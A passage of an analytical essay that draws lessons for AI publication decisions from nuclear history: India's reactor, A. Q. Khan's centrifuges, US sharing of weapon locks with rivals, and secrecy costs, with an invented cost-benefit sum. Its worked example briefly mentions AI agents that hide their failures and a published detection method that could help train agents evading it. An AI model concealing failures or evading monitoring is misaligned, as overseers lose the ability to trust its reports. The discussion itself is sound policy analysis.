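Homi Bhabha, who headed India's atomic programme, presided over the conference. The following year Canada agreed to give India a large research reactor, and the United States sold it heavy water to run it. India promised both countries that it would use them only for peaceful purposes, but neither insisted on inspections. The reactor started in 1960. By the mid-1960s Indian engineers had a reprocessing plant working at Trombay, near Bombay. It was based on the method the Americans had published, and an American firm gave some help with the design. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor. It called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise. The claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States had spent years testing nuclear explosives for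 digging canals and harbours.

This help was far more dangerous than the Norwegian iron, because it was with the step that was holding India back. A country with no reactor has no used fuel to reprocess, so the reactor and the heavy water probably mattered more than the papers from Geneva. India then took about ten years to go from separating plutonium to exploding it, mostly because its leaders had not decided whether they wanted a bomb. Indian opinion shifted towards building one after China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. Canada had judged the intentions of India's government in 1956, but the reactor was still making plutonium in 1974, under a different government.

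After the Indian test, the main supplier countries agreed to be much more careful about exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The United States has tried to keep even its closest partners from acquiring them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the suppliers to stop selling the plants to any country that did not already have them, but the suppliers could not agree.

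### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

To look for a pattern beyond India, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them, especially if they also faced military threats. This held even for help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. He suggested that such help makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to leaders who might otherwise not have considered one.

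In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig studied a much smaller set of transfers, which he called sensitive assistance: help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapon-grade material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Countries that received such assistance were more likely to acquire weapons than similar countries that did not. Kroenig argued that recipients could skip stages of design and gain tacit knowledge from people who had done the work before.

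Kroenig was also among the critics who replied to Fuhrmann in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Correspondence*. The biggest difficulty with Fuhrmann's result is establishing cause. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a research reactor, so the wish may have produced the agreement. Suppliers also do not choose recipients at random. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that they mostly helped countries for strategic reasons, and that concern about proliferation explained very little. Countries that matter strategically often have dangerous neighbours, which is itself a reason to want a bomb. A statistical model can allow for past military disputes, but not for a leader's private intentions. Counting agreements also treats one that led to nothing much the same as one that produced a working reactor.

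Nicholas Miller makes a different objection in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that a nuclear energy programme gives a country more of the skills needed to build a bomb. But he argues that it also attracts attention, which makes other countries more likely to discover a secret weapon programme. It also gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel. Miller found that countries with energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek weapons.

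These findings conflict less than they seem to. Miller studied countries with nuclear power programmes, whereas Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of them only for training or research. Proliferation is also rare, so help could multiply the risk and still lead to very few bombs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 in 1,000 countries without help start a weapon programme in a given year, compared with 6 in 1,000 countries with help. Help would triple the risk, but 994 of every 1,000 recipients would still not start a weapon programme that year.

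Kroenig's result seems the more secure of the two, since it is easy to see how a reprocessing plant shortens the way to a bomb. But it has the same problem of cause and effect, because countries that import such plants often want weapons already. It also doesn't show that everything else is safe to supply. Canada gave India a research reactor, and India did the remaining work towards a bomb largely by itself.

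### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

The Netherlands was a NATO member and never wanted nuclear weapons for itself or for Pakistan. From about 1960 it coordinated its secrecy rules on gas centrifuges with the United States, Britain and West Germany. The American government considered these machines so dangerous that it asked its own companies to stop working on them. In the early 1970s the three European countries formed a joint company, Urenco, to enrich uranium for power stations.

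Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, took a job in 1972 with an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He spoke German and Dutch, and in 1974 his employers sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo to help translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. That September, four months after India's nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered his help. He went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts.

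Quist records that the three European governments moved some centrifuge information into a less restricted category in 1974 to make the technology easier to sell. Khan had already been in his job for two years, and the documents he translated were still secret, so the change probably made little difference to what he learned. He got access because a subcontractor needed a metallurgist, and then a translator, and nobody checked closely enough what he was allowed to see.

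Pakistan still had to learn to build the machines and keep them running, and it did not produce weapon-grade uranium until the 1980s. The list of suppliers may have helped as much as the drawings, because it let Pakistan buy parts it could not yet make. From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received plans for a bomb, which it handed over when it gave up its programme in 2003. A Dutch official deciding in 1972 how far to trust the people working on centrifuges would have had no reason to consider Libya.

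## Why did the United States share nuclear safety devices with some rivals and not others?

The centrifuge drawings that Khan took to Pakistan made the world more dangerous, but some information about nuclear weapons can make it safer. Once a state has the bomb, even its enemies benefit if it knows how to prevent an accidental explosion or stop an officer from firing a weapon without orders.

American officials have several times considered helping rivals make their nuclear weapons safer. In 1962, one of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, they let the Soviet Union know about the locks on American weapons. In the 1990s they refused to give China similar help, although relations with China were much better than relations with the Soviet Union had been in 1962.

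### What the devices do

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Soldiers cannot arm the weapon without the code, which their superiors keep until they decide to release it.

The United States first wanted locks for the nuclear weapons it had placed with NATO forces in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy stopped sending more weapons until there were plans to fit locks. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he decided to buy locks for all the weapons in NATO commands, including those meant for American troops.

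A lock does not help if a bomber crash or a fire in a storage bunker sets off the ordinary high explosive in a nuclear weapon, as either could. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if an accidental detonation starting at any single point in that explosive would produce no significant nuclear yield. They can also use insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident.

Anyone can explain the idea of a coded lock in a sentence. But one-point safety depends on the warhead's design, so an engineer cannot give much practical advice about it without discussing how the warhead works.

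The American government had reason to want Soviet weapons protected against unauthorized use and accidents. A missile fired by a Soviet officer without orders would have killed as many Americans as one fired on Khrushchev's instructions, and the United States might have retaliated before learning that the launch was unauthorized. Even an accident inside the Soviet Union could have led to war if Soviet leaders had taken it for an attack.

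### The arguments against helping

One objection is that safety assistance rewards states for acquiring nuclear weapons, because a government might value being treated as a legitimate nuclear power. This objection is strongest for a country like North Korea. Pacific Forum (2017) nevertheless published a proposal that Washington consider limited, probably indirect, help with North Korean controls against unauthorised use. Its reasoning was that mobile missiles able to reach the United States would make a crisis more dangerous.

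Making a state's weapons safer may also lead it to deploy them in riskier ways. If a lock removed nine tenths of the risk that someone fires a ready weapon without orders, the recipient would have to keep more than ten times as many weapons ready before the total risk exceeded its old level. A country that already has hundreds of weapons is unlikely to do that. But a country that keeps its warheads and missiles apart in peacetime has almost none of this risk, so the danger could increase if its generals began keeping even a few weapons assembled because they had locks.

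Sharing also carries risks for the giver. A rival who studies an American lock may learn how to defeat one, and discussions of warhead safety may reveal how American warheads work. Politicians would find it hard to explain to voters why the government spent money improving an enemy's nuclear weapons.

Officials have sometimes given a legal reason instead. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen and brought back a Chinese request for help with PALs. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), by another former Los Alamos director.

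The legal argument against sharing looks weak in China's case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping non-nuclear states to get nuclear weapons, but it counts any country that exploded one before 1967 as a nuclear state, and China did so in 1964. The treaty also forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, but a lock would give China neither. The argument is stronger in Pakistan's case, because Pakistan first tested a bomb in 1998 and therefore counts as non-nuclear under the treaty.

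Publishing the basic idea would avoid some of these problems, since it would not reward any particular government. Lewis (2007), an arms control specialist, recalled a friend's argument that the 1999 coup in Pakistan showed the need to declassify basic information about PALs. But people who wanted to defeat the locks could read it too, so the case for publishing the general principle is much stronger than the case for publishing the details.

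### Ding's four cases

These objections applied to some extent to every rival, so they do not explain why the United States helped some and refused others. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can share a basic idea in a speech, but complex safety methods involve tacit knowledge, so engineers from the two countries have to meet regularly. Those meetings can also expose the weapon's design, and governments are unlikely to allow them unless the engineers have already built some trust.

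Ding used archival documents and interviews to test this, comparing four cases in which the United States was in a position to share technology. He chose cases that differed in how complex the technology was and whether the United States shared it.

| Case | Technology | Contact between weapon engineers | Recipient's experience with weapons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic idea of coded locks | Very little | Advanced | Shared |
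| China, 1990–99 | Complex safety methods | Visits, then a few narrow projects | Far less than America's | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex safety methods | Very little | Far less than America's | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safety methods | Regular | Similar to America's | Shared |

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, mentioned the American locks in a public speech in Michigan, and officials hoped the Soviet government would notice. Soviet engineers could design their own locks to fit weapons no American had seen, so he did not have to provide one or explain how to build it. The speech's effect is hard to judge because Soviet leaders already had good reasons to keep tight control of their warheads.

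The exchange with Russia was much closer. Engineers from American and Russian weapon laboratories began visiting each other and working together in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. The two governments did not agree to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads until December 1994.

The United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but withheld the technology that would have gone inside them. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, judged that substantial American assistance had left the arsenal largely safe and secure in peacetime. The limit to peacetime matters because guards and fences protect a warhead less well once the army has moved it out of its bunker during a crisis, while a coded lock would move with the weapon.

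The pattern fits Ding's explanation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which treats the locks on nuclear weapons (PALs) as a precedent for AI, similarly concludes that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. But RAND bases this conclusion on cooperation with the Soviet Union on PALs, the one case in Ding's comparison where regular contact between weapon engineers was not needed. The case of Russia in the 1990s supports the conclusion better.

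### The laboratory exchange with China

China is the best test of Ding's argument, because its weapon scientists had some contact with the Americans. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, had been arranging visits since the late 1970s. In 1988 he brought five Chinese weapon scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb.

In October 1994 Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, took four colleagues to Mianyang, the main site of the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. His laboratory had already concluded that Chinese weapons were apparently not one-point safe and did not use insensitive explosives, so China had to rely on careful handling. His Chinese hosts were particularly interested in working together on weapon safety.

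Hecker recommended a programme covering basic science, the conversion of defence work to civilian uses, nonproliferation and weapon safety. The State Department limited it to nonproliferation and safeguards. Officials from six agencies supervised the exchange. Many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

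This is a problem for Ding's explanation. Engineers on both sides wanted closer contact, but American officials stopped it from developing for political reasons. Los Alamos lost touch with many of the Chinese weapon scientists it knew because the approved projects involved other people. The lack of regular contact was therefore partly a result of Washington's reluctance to share, so it can't fully explain that reluctance.

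But Hecker's account also supports part of Ding's argument. He and his colleagues planned to work on less sensitive science until the two sides trusted each other enough to discuss warhead safety. If they were right, the engineers needed both political approval in 1994 and several years of ordinary cooperation.

The most important project in the exchange between American and Chinese weapon laboratories was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of ways to protect and account for nuclear material. In January 1999, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox completed a secret report concluding that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The exchange ended after the accusations became public. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) attributes the formal suspension to the Chinese laboratories,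 while American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact.

A panel headed by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence that spring for the American intelligence services. It agreed that China had obtained secret warhead information by espionage, and thought this had probably helped China focus on the right lines of work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also recommended assessing the laboratory contacts separately, because they might be valuable for weapon safety and control. Congress was unwilling to distinguish between stolen warhead designs and an exchange about guarding plutonium.

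Starting in 2004, Hecker tried to revive the exchange. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapon academy, supported him, but the general in charge of the Chinese programme wanted the American government to state in a letter that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapon complex, got the Bush administration to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial.

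The condition was understandable, because the Cox Report had embarrassed the Chinese scientists as well. Many Chinese people believed its claim that their country's advances depended on stolen secrets, and the programme's pioneers found that even friends and relatives doubted their achievements. A state can therefore lose prestige by accepting help, particularly if the giver later describes the help as theft.

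The two sides also wanted different things from the exchange. Washington had offered to cooperate on protecting nuclear material and related subjects, but Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked in those areas. The academy was much more interested in basic science, which would help it maintain its weapons without testing them.

### Did the refusal make anyone safer?

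Hecker thinks the United States lost more than it gained by ending the exchange. The visits had given Americans an exceptional view of Chinese weapon laboratories, and China improved its weapons anyway. In July 1996 it tested a device that it claimed had demonstrated the use of insensitive explosives. Hecker and his colleagues guessed in 1994 that Russia might have helped China with PALs. China's weapon laboratories began working with Russia's in the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons, and Hecker says the cooperation continues.

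If China could get help from Russia or solve the problems itself, the American refusal to help may have delayed safer Chinese weapons without stopping China from building better ones. The delay still mattered because an accident could have happened in the meantime. But nobody outside China knows whether the Chinese would have trusted American advice, or how much sooner it would have made their weapons safe.

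Hecker championed the exchange and ran one of the laboratories that the Cox Report accused of lax security, so he has reasons to defend it. But his account also contains some of the best evidence against the exchange. He says China was more interested in how Americans organised weapons research than in particular secrets, because information about "what" soon goes out of date, "whereas learning the 'how' could last forever". The Chinese academy later rebuilt itself along American lines, and scientists who had trained in the West brought back habits such as checking computer codes carefully against experiments.

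These habits are useful both for keeping an old warhead safe and for designing a new one, so the regular contact that complex safety methods require can pass on much more than safety knowledge. American officials in 1994 could not have assumed that discussing accidents would help China only to avoid them. If they made a mistake, they probably gave too little weight to the harm an accident would do and to what they could learn from the visits.

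The safeguards work that Washington did allow seems to have been worthwhile. It helped China protect nuclear material at civilian sites, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive sources. Hecker believes the weapon sites benefited too, because the civilian institutes passed on what they had learned. But he says the Americans are not sure how much the weapon sites adopted, since they had lost their direct contacts there. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down, but non-governmental experts still meet. Their most recent meeting was near Beijing in July 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped organise it (NTI, 2026).

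### Other explanations for the pattern

In Ding's cases, the United States shared complex methods only with Russia, which differed from China and Pakistan in several ways besides regular contact.

The most important reason may be that Russia had less to learn, so helping it was less likely to teach it something new about building weapons. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had carried out about 45. Hecker says that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, but that China would clearly have had more to learn from the Americans. Britain also had less to learn when Congress let it have weapon designs in 1958.

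Russia also seemed to need help more urgently than China. The Soviet collapse had left thousands of weapons and large stocks of fissile material in a country that could hardly pay the people guarding them. Hecker expected to find similar turmoil in China in 1994 but did not. American politicians could defend helping Russia as a way to keep warheads from being lost or stolen. It would have been harder to explain to voters why the United States should improve the safety of Chinese weapons that appeared to be under firm control.

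Hostility between the United States and the other country explains less. If hostility had been decisive, the United States would not have told the Soviet Union about its nuclear weapon locks two months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it would have been more willing to help China in the 1990s. But hostility may still have mattered for complex methods, where the United States had more to lose by sharing.

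Four cases cannot separate these explanations, especially with only one example of complex methods being shared. A better test would be a rival that had much less weapons experience than the United States but whose engineers had worked closely with Americans for years. Ding's explanation would look stronger if Washington shared complex safety methods with that rival, while a refusal would make the difference in experience look more important. Ding's argument is more convincing about why complex help is hard to give, even when both governments want it, than about why they want it.

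### Recipients' fear of hidden access

Ding's comparison covers what the United States was willing to share, but a rival also has to be willing to accept it. American newspapers reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared any American device in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapons. They also worried that American experts would learn where the weapons were and how they worked. Pakistan says it has developed its own coded locks.

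Pakistan's fear was reasonable, because it relied on its weapons to deter India and some Americans openly discussed seizing or disabling them if Pakistan's government fell. A promise that the locks contained nothing else would have done little to reassure Pakistan. To check for itself, it would have needed to understand the locks completely, including the details that the United States wanted to protect. And to confirm that the locks would work, the Americans would have needed to know more about Pakistan's warheads than Pakistan wanted to tell them.

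If the United States shared only the idea of a lock, as in McNaughton's speech, Soviet engineers could build their own without worrying that the Americans had tampered with it. Sharing only the idea is less useful for making a warhead one-point safe, because engineers also need to know how to change the design and check that the change has worked. In 1994, China's weapon designers knew what insensitive explosives were for, but they still wanted several more nuclear tests before they agreed to stop testing.

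## How can a release be weighted by who receives it?

American officials who considered discussing warhead safety with China had to weigh the accidents their advice might prevent against the help it might give Chinese weapon designers. The simple sum below includes both effects. No government used it, and its numbers are invented, but it shows which facts a decision about sharing depends on.

### The sum

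Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to publish a paper. Its capability content would help readers build a more powerful system, and its safety content would help them prevent accidents. Four quantities matter for each recipient:

- *s* is the harm the recipient would avoid by adopting the safety content.
- *p* is the probability that it will adopt the safety content if it gets the paper.
- *c* is the harm to expect from each month by which the recipient reaches its goal sooner.
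- *m* is the number of months the capability content saves it.

The value of reaching one recipient is *ps* − *cm*. Adding this up over all the recipients gives the value of the release:

*V* = Σ (*ps* − *cm*)

If *V* is positive, the release does more good than harm. The size of *c* depends largely on the recipient's caution, meaning how far it limits the danger its own use of a technology creates for others. The size of *m* depends on the recipient's bottleneck and on what it can learn elsewhere, as the two-task calculation showed for the Soviet bomb.

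The Atomic Energy Commission's 1950 test was whether a release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. This is a special case with two recipients and no safety content. American progress counts as a benefit, so *c* is −1 for the United States, +1 for the Soviet Union and zero for every other country. A finding that saves the Americans six months and the Soviets four scores 6 − 4 = +2, and the Commission would release it. An official who thought a month of Soviet progress did twice as much harm as a month of American progress did good would get 6 − 8 = −2 and keep it secret.

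### Three AI developers

Suppose that a leading AI laboratory has found a cheaper way to train AI agents, along with a way to catch agents that hide their failures. Three other developers would read the paper. One is careful and has decent safety methods of its own. Another is a fast follower, which can quickly reproduce what the leader has done. The third is careless. It has no comparable safety method, so it has the most to gain from this one, but it probably won't bother to use it. One unit of harm is the harm expected if the fast follower finishes a month sooner.

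| Developer | *s* | *p* | *c* | *m* | Harm avoided (*ps*) | Harm from speed (*cm*) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | +1.3 |
| Fast follower | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Careless | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 |
| Total | | | | | 5.8 | 8.5 | −2.7 |

On these numbers, the laboratory should not publish. But suppose all three developers would have the training method within half a month anyway. Then *m* is 0.5 for each of them, the harm from speed falls to 1.75, and the total becomes +4.05. In that case the laboratory should publish, because withholding the paper would hardly slow anyone down and would deprive all three of the safety method.

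The answer also changes if the careless developer becomes more likely to use the safety method. With the original values of *m*, the total turns positive once that developer's *p* passes 0.47. If the regular contact between engineers that Ding emphasised raised *p* from 0.2 to 0.6, the total would be +1.3.

The careless developer accounts for 6.0 of the 8.5 units of harm from speed, so it is the strongest reason to withhold the paper. Its adoption of the safety method also matters most, because raising *p* by 0.1 avoids 1.0 unit of harm at the careless developer, 0.4 at the fast follower and 0.2 at the careful one. A laboratory with limited time to teach others its safety methods might therefore do best to spend it on the developer it trusts least. American officials reasoned similarly when they let the Soviet Union know about coded locks.

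If the laboratory could publish the safety method by itself, the total would be +5.8. This isn't always possible, because safety knowledge can be useful for other purposes. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of a detection system whose published design helps attackers avoid detection. Similarly, a developer who knew exactly how the laboratory caught agents hiding their failures might, even by accident, train agents that the laboratory could not catch.

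### Publishing to everyone or sharing with a few

A laboratory that can't separate the two kinds of content might instead choose its readers. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a guide to handling dangerous information, lists both options. In the example, sharing the whole paper with only the careful developer is worth +1.3. Adding the fast follower makes no difference, and adding the careless developer lowers the total to −2.7. Sharing the paper selectively is better here than publishing it or withholding it from everyone.

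In 1940, Gregory Breit ran a system for restricting who received fission papers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the possibility of AI researchers similarly sharing some results only among people and organisations that had good information security and met ethical standards. One example was AI research on hacking, which trusted organisations could use to find weaknesses in software. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommended selective openness for advanced open-weight models, whose trained parameters people outside the developer can obtain.

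Selective circulation works only if the recipients keep the paper to themselves. If a leak would have the same effect as publication, sharing with the careful developer is worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak is below about 33 per cent. But a thief might take the training method and ignore the safety method. If a leak gave the other two developers only the capability content, the limit would fall to about 16 per cent. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would leak from AI projects even with security as good as that of Los Alamos. If Ord is right, a trusted group could delay the careless developer from getting the method, but probably not for long.

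The other drawback is that the careless developer, which needs the safety method most, does not get it. The laboratory could try sharing the full paper with trusted developers and discussing only safety with the others. An Energy Department working group set up in 1990 suggested a similar exception for nuclear secrets. According to Quist, the group wanted Congress to let the government share some Restricted Data with selected nations to help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

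Somebody also has to decide who belongs to the trusted group, and a developer left out may reasonably suspect that its competitors want to hold it back. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls for principles for sharing information about potentially dangerous AI capabilities, and argues that the speed of AI development makes these principles a priority. With agreed criteria for membership, an excluded developer would at least know what it had to change.

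### What Shevlane and Dafoe count

Shevlane and Dafoe developed their framework to judge whether publishing research would do more to help people misuse a technology or to help others defend against that misuse. They leave out the wider benefits of science, such as economic growth, and say the answer should be only one input in deciding whether to publish.

Their framework helps estimate *m*. A publication saves a reader little time if the reader would have found the information anyway or cannot use it. The readers who gain most are therefore in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but not discover it. If the careless developer had too few engineers to use the new training method, its *m* would be zero and the total in the example would rise to +3.3. The laboratory can also influence *m* by choosing what to release, since far more people can use a finished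 tool or a trained model than can use a description of the basic idea.

The framework also helps in estimating the safety terms. Software companies can often fix a security flaw within weeks of hearing about it and send the fix to users automatically, so *s* and *p* are both high. But in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which few owners would have wanted to do, so *p* was low. For research on a virus that nobody can vaccinate against, *s* might be close to zero. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn AI researchers against assuming that disclosure will help defenders as much as it often does in computer security.

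They mainly divide readers into attackers and defenders, which suits deliberate misuse. The careless developer in the example is neither. It intends no harm, and the same paper could make its work both faster and safer. They suggest in an appendix that their analysis is relevant to careless use. But for rivals like the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons to prevent an accidental explosion, it seems better to give each recipient both a safety term and a speed term.

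Shevlane and Dafoe also object to part of the reasoning behind the +4.05 total. Researchers often argue that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Their objection is easier to see with several laboratories. Suppose three laboratories have each found the new training method and the safety method, and each expects another to publish the training method within half a month. Each calculates that publishing has a value of +4.05, so all three publish. But the result is −2.7 compared with all three staying silent. Joliot gave Szilard a similar reason for publishing in 1939.

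Something like this happened after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the trained weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding the model was futile. They showed that it was easy to copy, but by publishing their copy they also ensured that withholding the original would fail.

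The rule seems right when laboratories can persuade one another to wait, but not when a laboratory knows that a rival is about to publish and can't prevent it. Ignoring the rival's plans would then mean withholding a useful safety method without slowing anyone down much. The Atomic Energy Commission was stricter on certain topics. Quist reports that in March 1947 it told reviewers they could not justify releasing information on the grounds that someone abroad had published it since March 1946. This avoided confirming that the foreign publication was right, but it also kept Americans from discussing information that foreigners could read.

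### Who sets the weights?

The sum is only as reliable as its estimates, and the laboratory that makes the discovery will usually choose them. If it decides that each month of the careless developer's progress does 1 unit of harm instead of 2, the total becomes +0.3 and the laboratory can publish. A laboratory has a reason to call its competitors careless if it wants to protect its lead, or careful if it wants attention or new recruits.

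Commercial interests make it hard to tell when a developer is withholding research for safety. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), developers increasingly keep their algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons. A company could easily describe such a decision as caution. The same work suggests that both governments and developers may need to restrict publication of the most dangerous insights. A government would care less about the company's profits, but it would have interests of its own, as the Commission did in the case of the radiation experiments.

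Supporters of openness can have just as much at stake. In July 2026, Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies signed it, including NVIDIA, which sells the chips these models run on. A few days later, Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides dominated the debate and kept it shallow. Self-interest doesn't make the signatories wrong. They argued, for example, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, which is a real drawback of withholding them.

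A laboratory could make its bias easier to challenge by publishing the point at which its answer changes. In the example, the total is positive if the careless developer's *c* is below 1.1 and negative if it is above. An outsider who knows nothing about the training method may still have a useful opinion about whether that developer's *c* is above or below 1.1. The laboratory could do the same for *p* and *m*.

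Even honest insiders can get *m* wrong. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the historian Alex Wellerstein said that people inside the nuclear secrecy system rarely have experience finding out what the public already knows. They are therefore likely to overestimate how much time a release would save. Insiders also disagree about what to withhold. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same classification guide, censored by different people, and could sometimes recover the full text by combining them.

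Wellerstein thinks it would help to involve more people, as American classification officials did in the 1990s when they met historians, university scientists, and people who lived near weapons plants or downwind of test sites. He doesn't expect such conversations to change the system quickly, but he thinks they might show officials how to explain more without revealing secrets. But officials can't always explain fully, because saying exactly why something is dangerous may reveal the secret.

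A recipient's caution can also change after a release, as India's government changed after Canada agreed to supply its reactor. In the sum, *c* should therefore describe how careful the recipient will be when it reaches its goal, possibly years after the release. If a new owner took over the careful developer and raised its *c* from 0.5 to 3, the value of having shared the paper with it would fall from +1.3 to −1.2. The laboratory could stop sending it new papers but could not take back the old one. Recipients can also pass information on, as Khan did.

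### What secrecy costs, and when Wellerstein thinks it is worth it

The sum so far counts only developers, but withholding a paper also keeps it from researchers who could improve the method or find mistakes in it. Vannevar Bush raised this problem in a September 1945 letter to Truman, which Wellerstein quotes in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Bush wrote that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. He expected Russia to benefit considerably from American work through espionage anyway, while the Americans would learn little from Russian work.

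The sum can also include outside critics as another recipient. Suppose they don't build AI systems, so their *c* is zero, but they have a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw in the safety method that would otherwise cause 9 units of harm. They add 2.7, which cancels the −2.7 from the three developers. This estimate is hard to make because nobody knows in advance what critics will find, but leaving critics out means assuming they will find nothing.

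Secrecy may also make the laboratory's own decisions worse. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* discusses the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that secret projects tend to make technical decisions on political grounds, and that secrecy makes corruption easier because nobody has to justify a decision to outsiders. The damage is likely to be greatest in ambitious projects, which often need to admit mistakes and change direction. According to Hatz, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe also argued that secrecy could severely damage both deliberation inside organisations working on AI and the trust needed for cooperation. The Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample, since it was secret, ambitious and successful, though Szilard blamed its secrecy for delaying the bomb.

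Wellerstein has no formal list of conditions for justified secrecy, but he implies several in his interview with D'Agostino. One is that the information must be useful in written form. The code of a computer virus is the finished weapon, whereas someone with instructions for processing plutonium still needs skill, equipment and plutonium. By this standard, secrecy would do more to protect a trained AI model that anyone could run than a paper that only a few laboratories could apply; in the sum, the two have different values of *m*.

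The delay also has to be useful. Wellerstein thinks the best argument for nuclear secrecy is that it may slow a country down or raise its costs, leaving more time for diplomacy. He considers this reasonable but hard to prove. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* describes his view that secrecy may do little more than slow proliferation slightly. The sum shows this less clearly because it treats *c* as fixed. A month's delay is worth much more if governments use it to negotiate than if they do nothing.

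Wellerstein also understands why officials are cautious about individual facts. Releasing one might slightly help research in solid-state physics, but it might also help a dangerous government or a terrorist group get a bomb. Officials can release a fact later but cannot withdraw it once it is public. The *Bulletin*, which generally opposed secrecy, held back some information about the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s for this reason.

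This reasoning is sensible for one fact, but officials can reuse it for the next. Most people who set up the wartime controls expected them to end soon after the war. In *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance*, Wellerstein (2016) compares secrecy to a glue that sticks to everything once a little is introduced. He told D'Agostino that the result was a huge collection of mostly unimportant secrets that together discouraged public debate about nuclear weapons. The sum would miss this harm because it considers each paper separately, and no single secret does much damage to public debate.

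He does not think abolishing secrecy is the answer. In his contribution to Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-11* (2023), he observed that opponents of secrecy often accepted that some of it was necessary but trusted only themselves to decide what should be secret. He also warned that secrecy systems are easier to create than to dismantle. A laboratory that withholds a paper can publish it next year, but by then it may have a review office, a list of approved readers and employees who are used to refusing release. Putting an expiry date on each decision to withhold would help, because someone would have to argue for keeping the paper secret after that date.

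## Which nuclear lessons hold for AI research?

In 1945, it was roughly true that a rival needed scarce material, that one government held the secrets, and that the rival could get them only by reading or stealing documents. A laboratory that draws on nuclear history when weighing a release may assume the same is true of AI, but each assumption needs checking first.

Hatz found that scholars throughout the literature point out differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is general-purpose software built by private companies, it changes quickly, and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments to agree on its dangers. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because nuclear history can supply concepts, make radical proposals easier to discuss, and help people anticipate what will fail. On this view, learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson.

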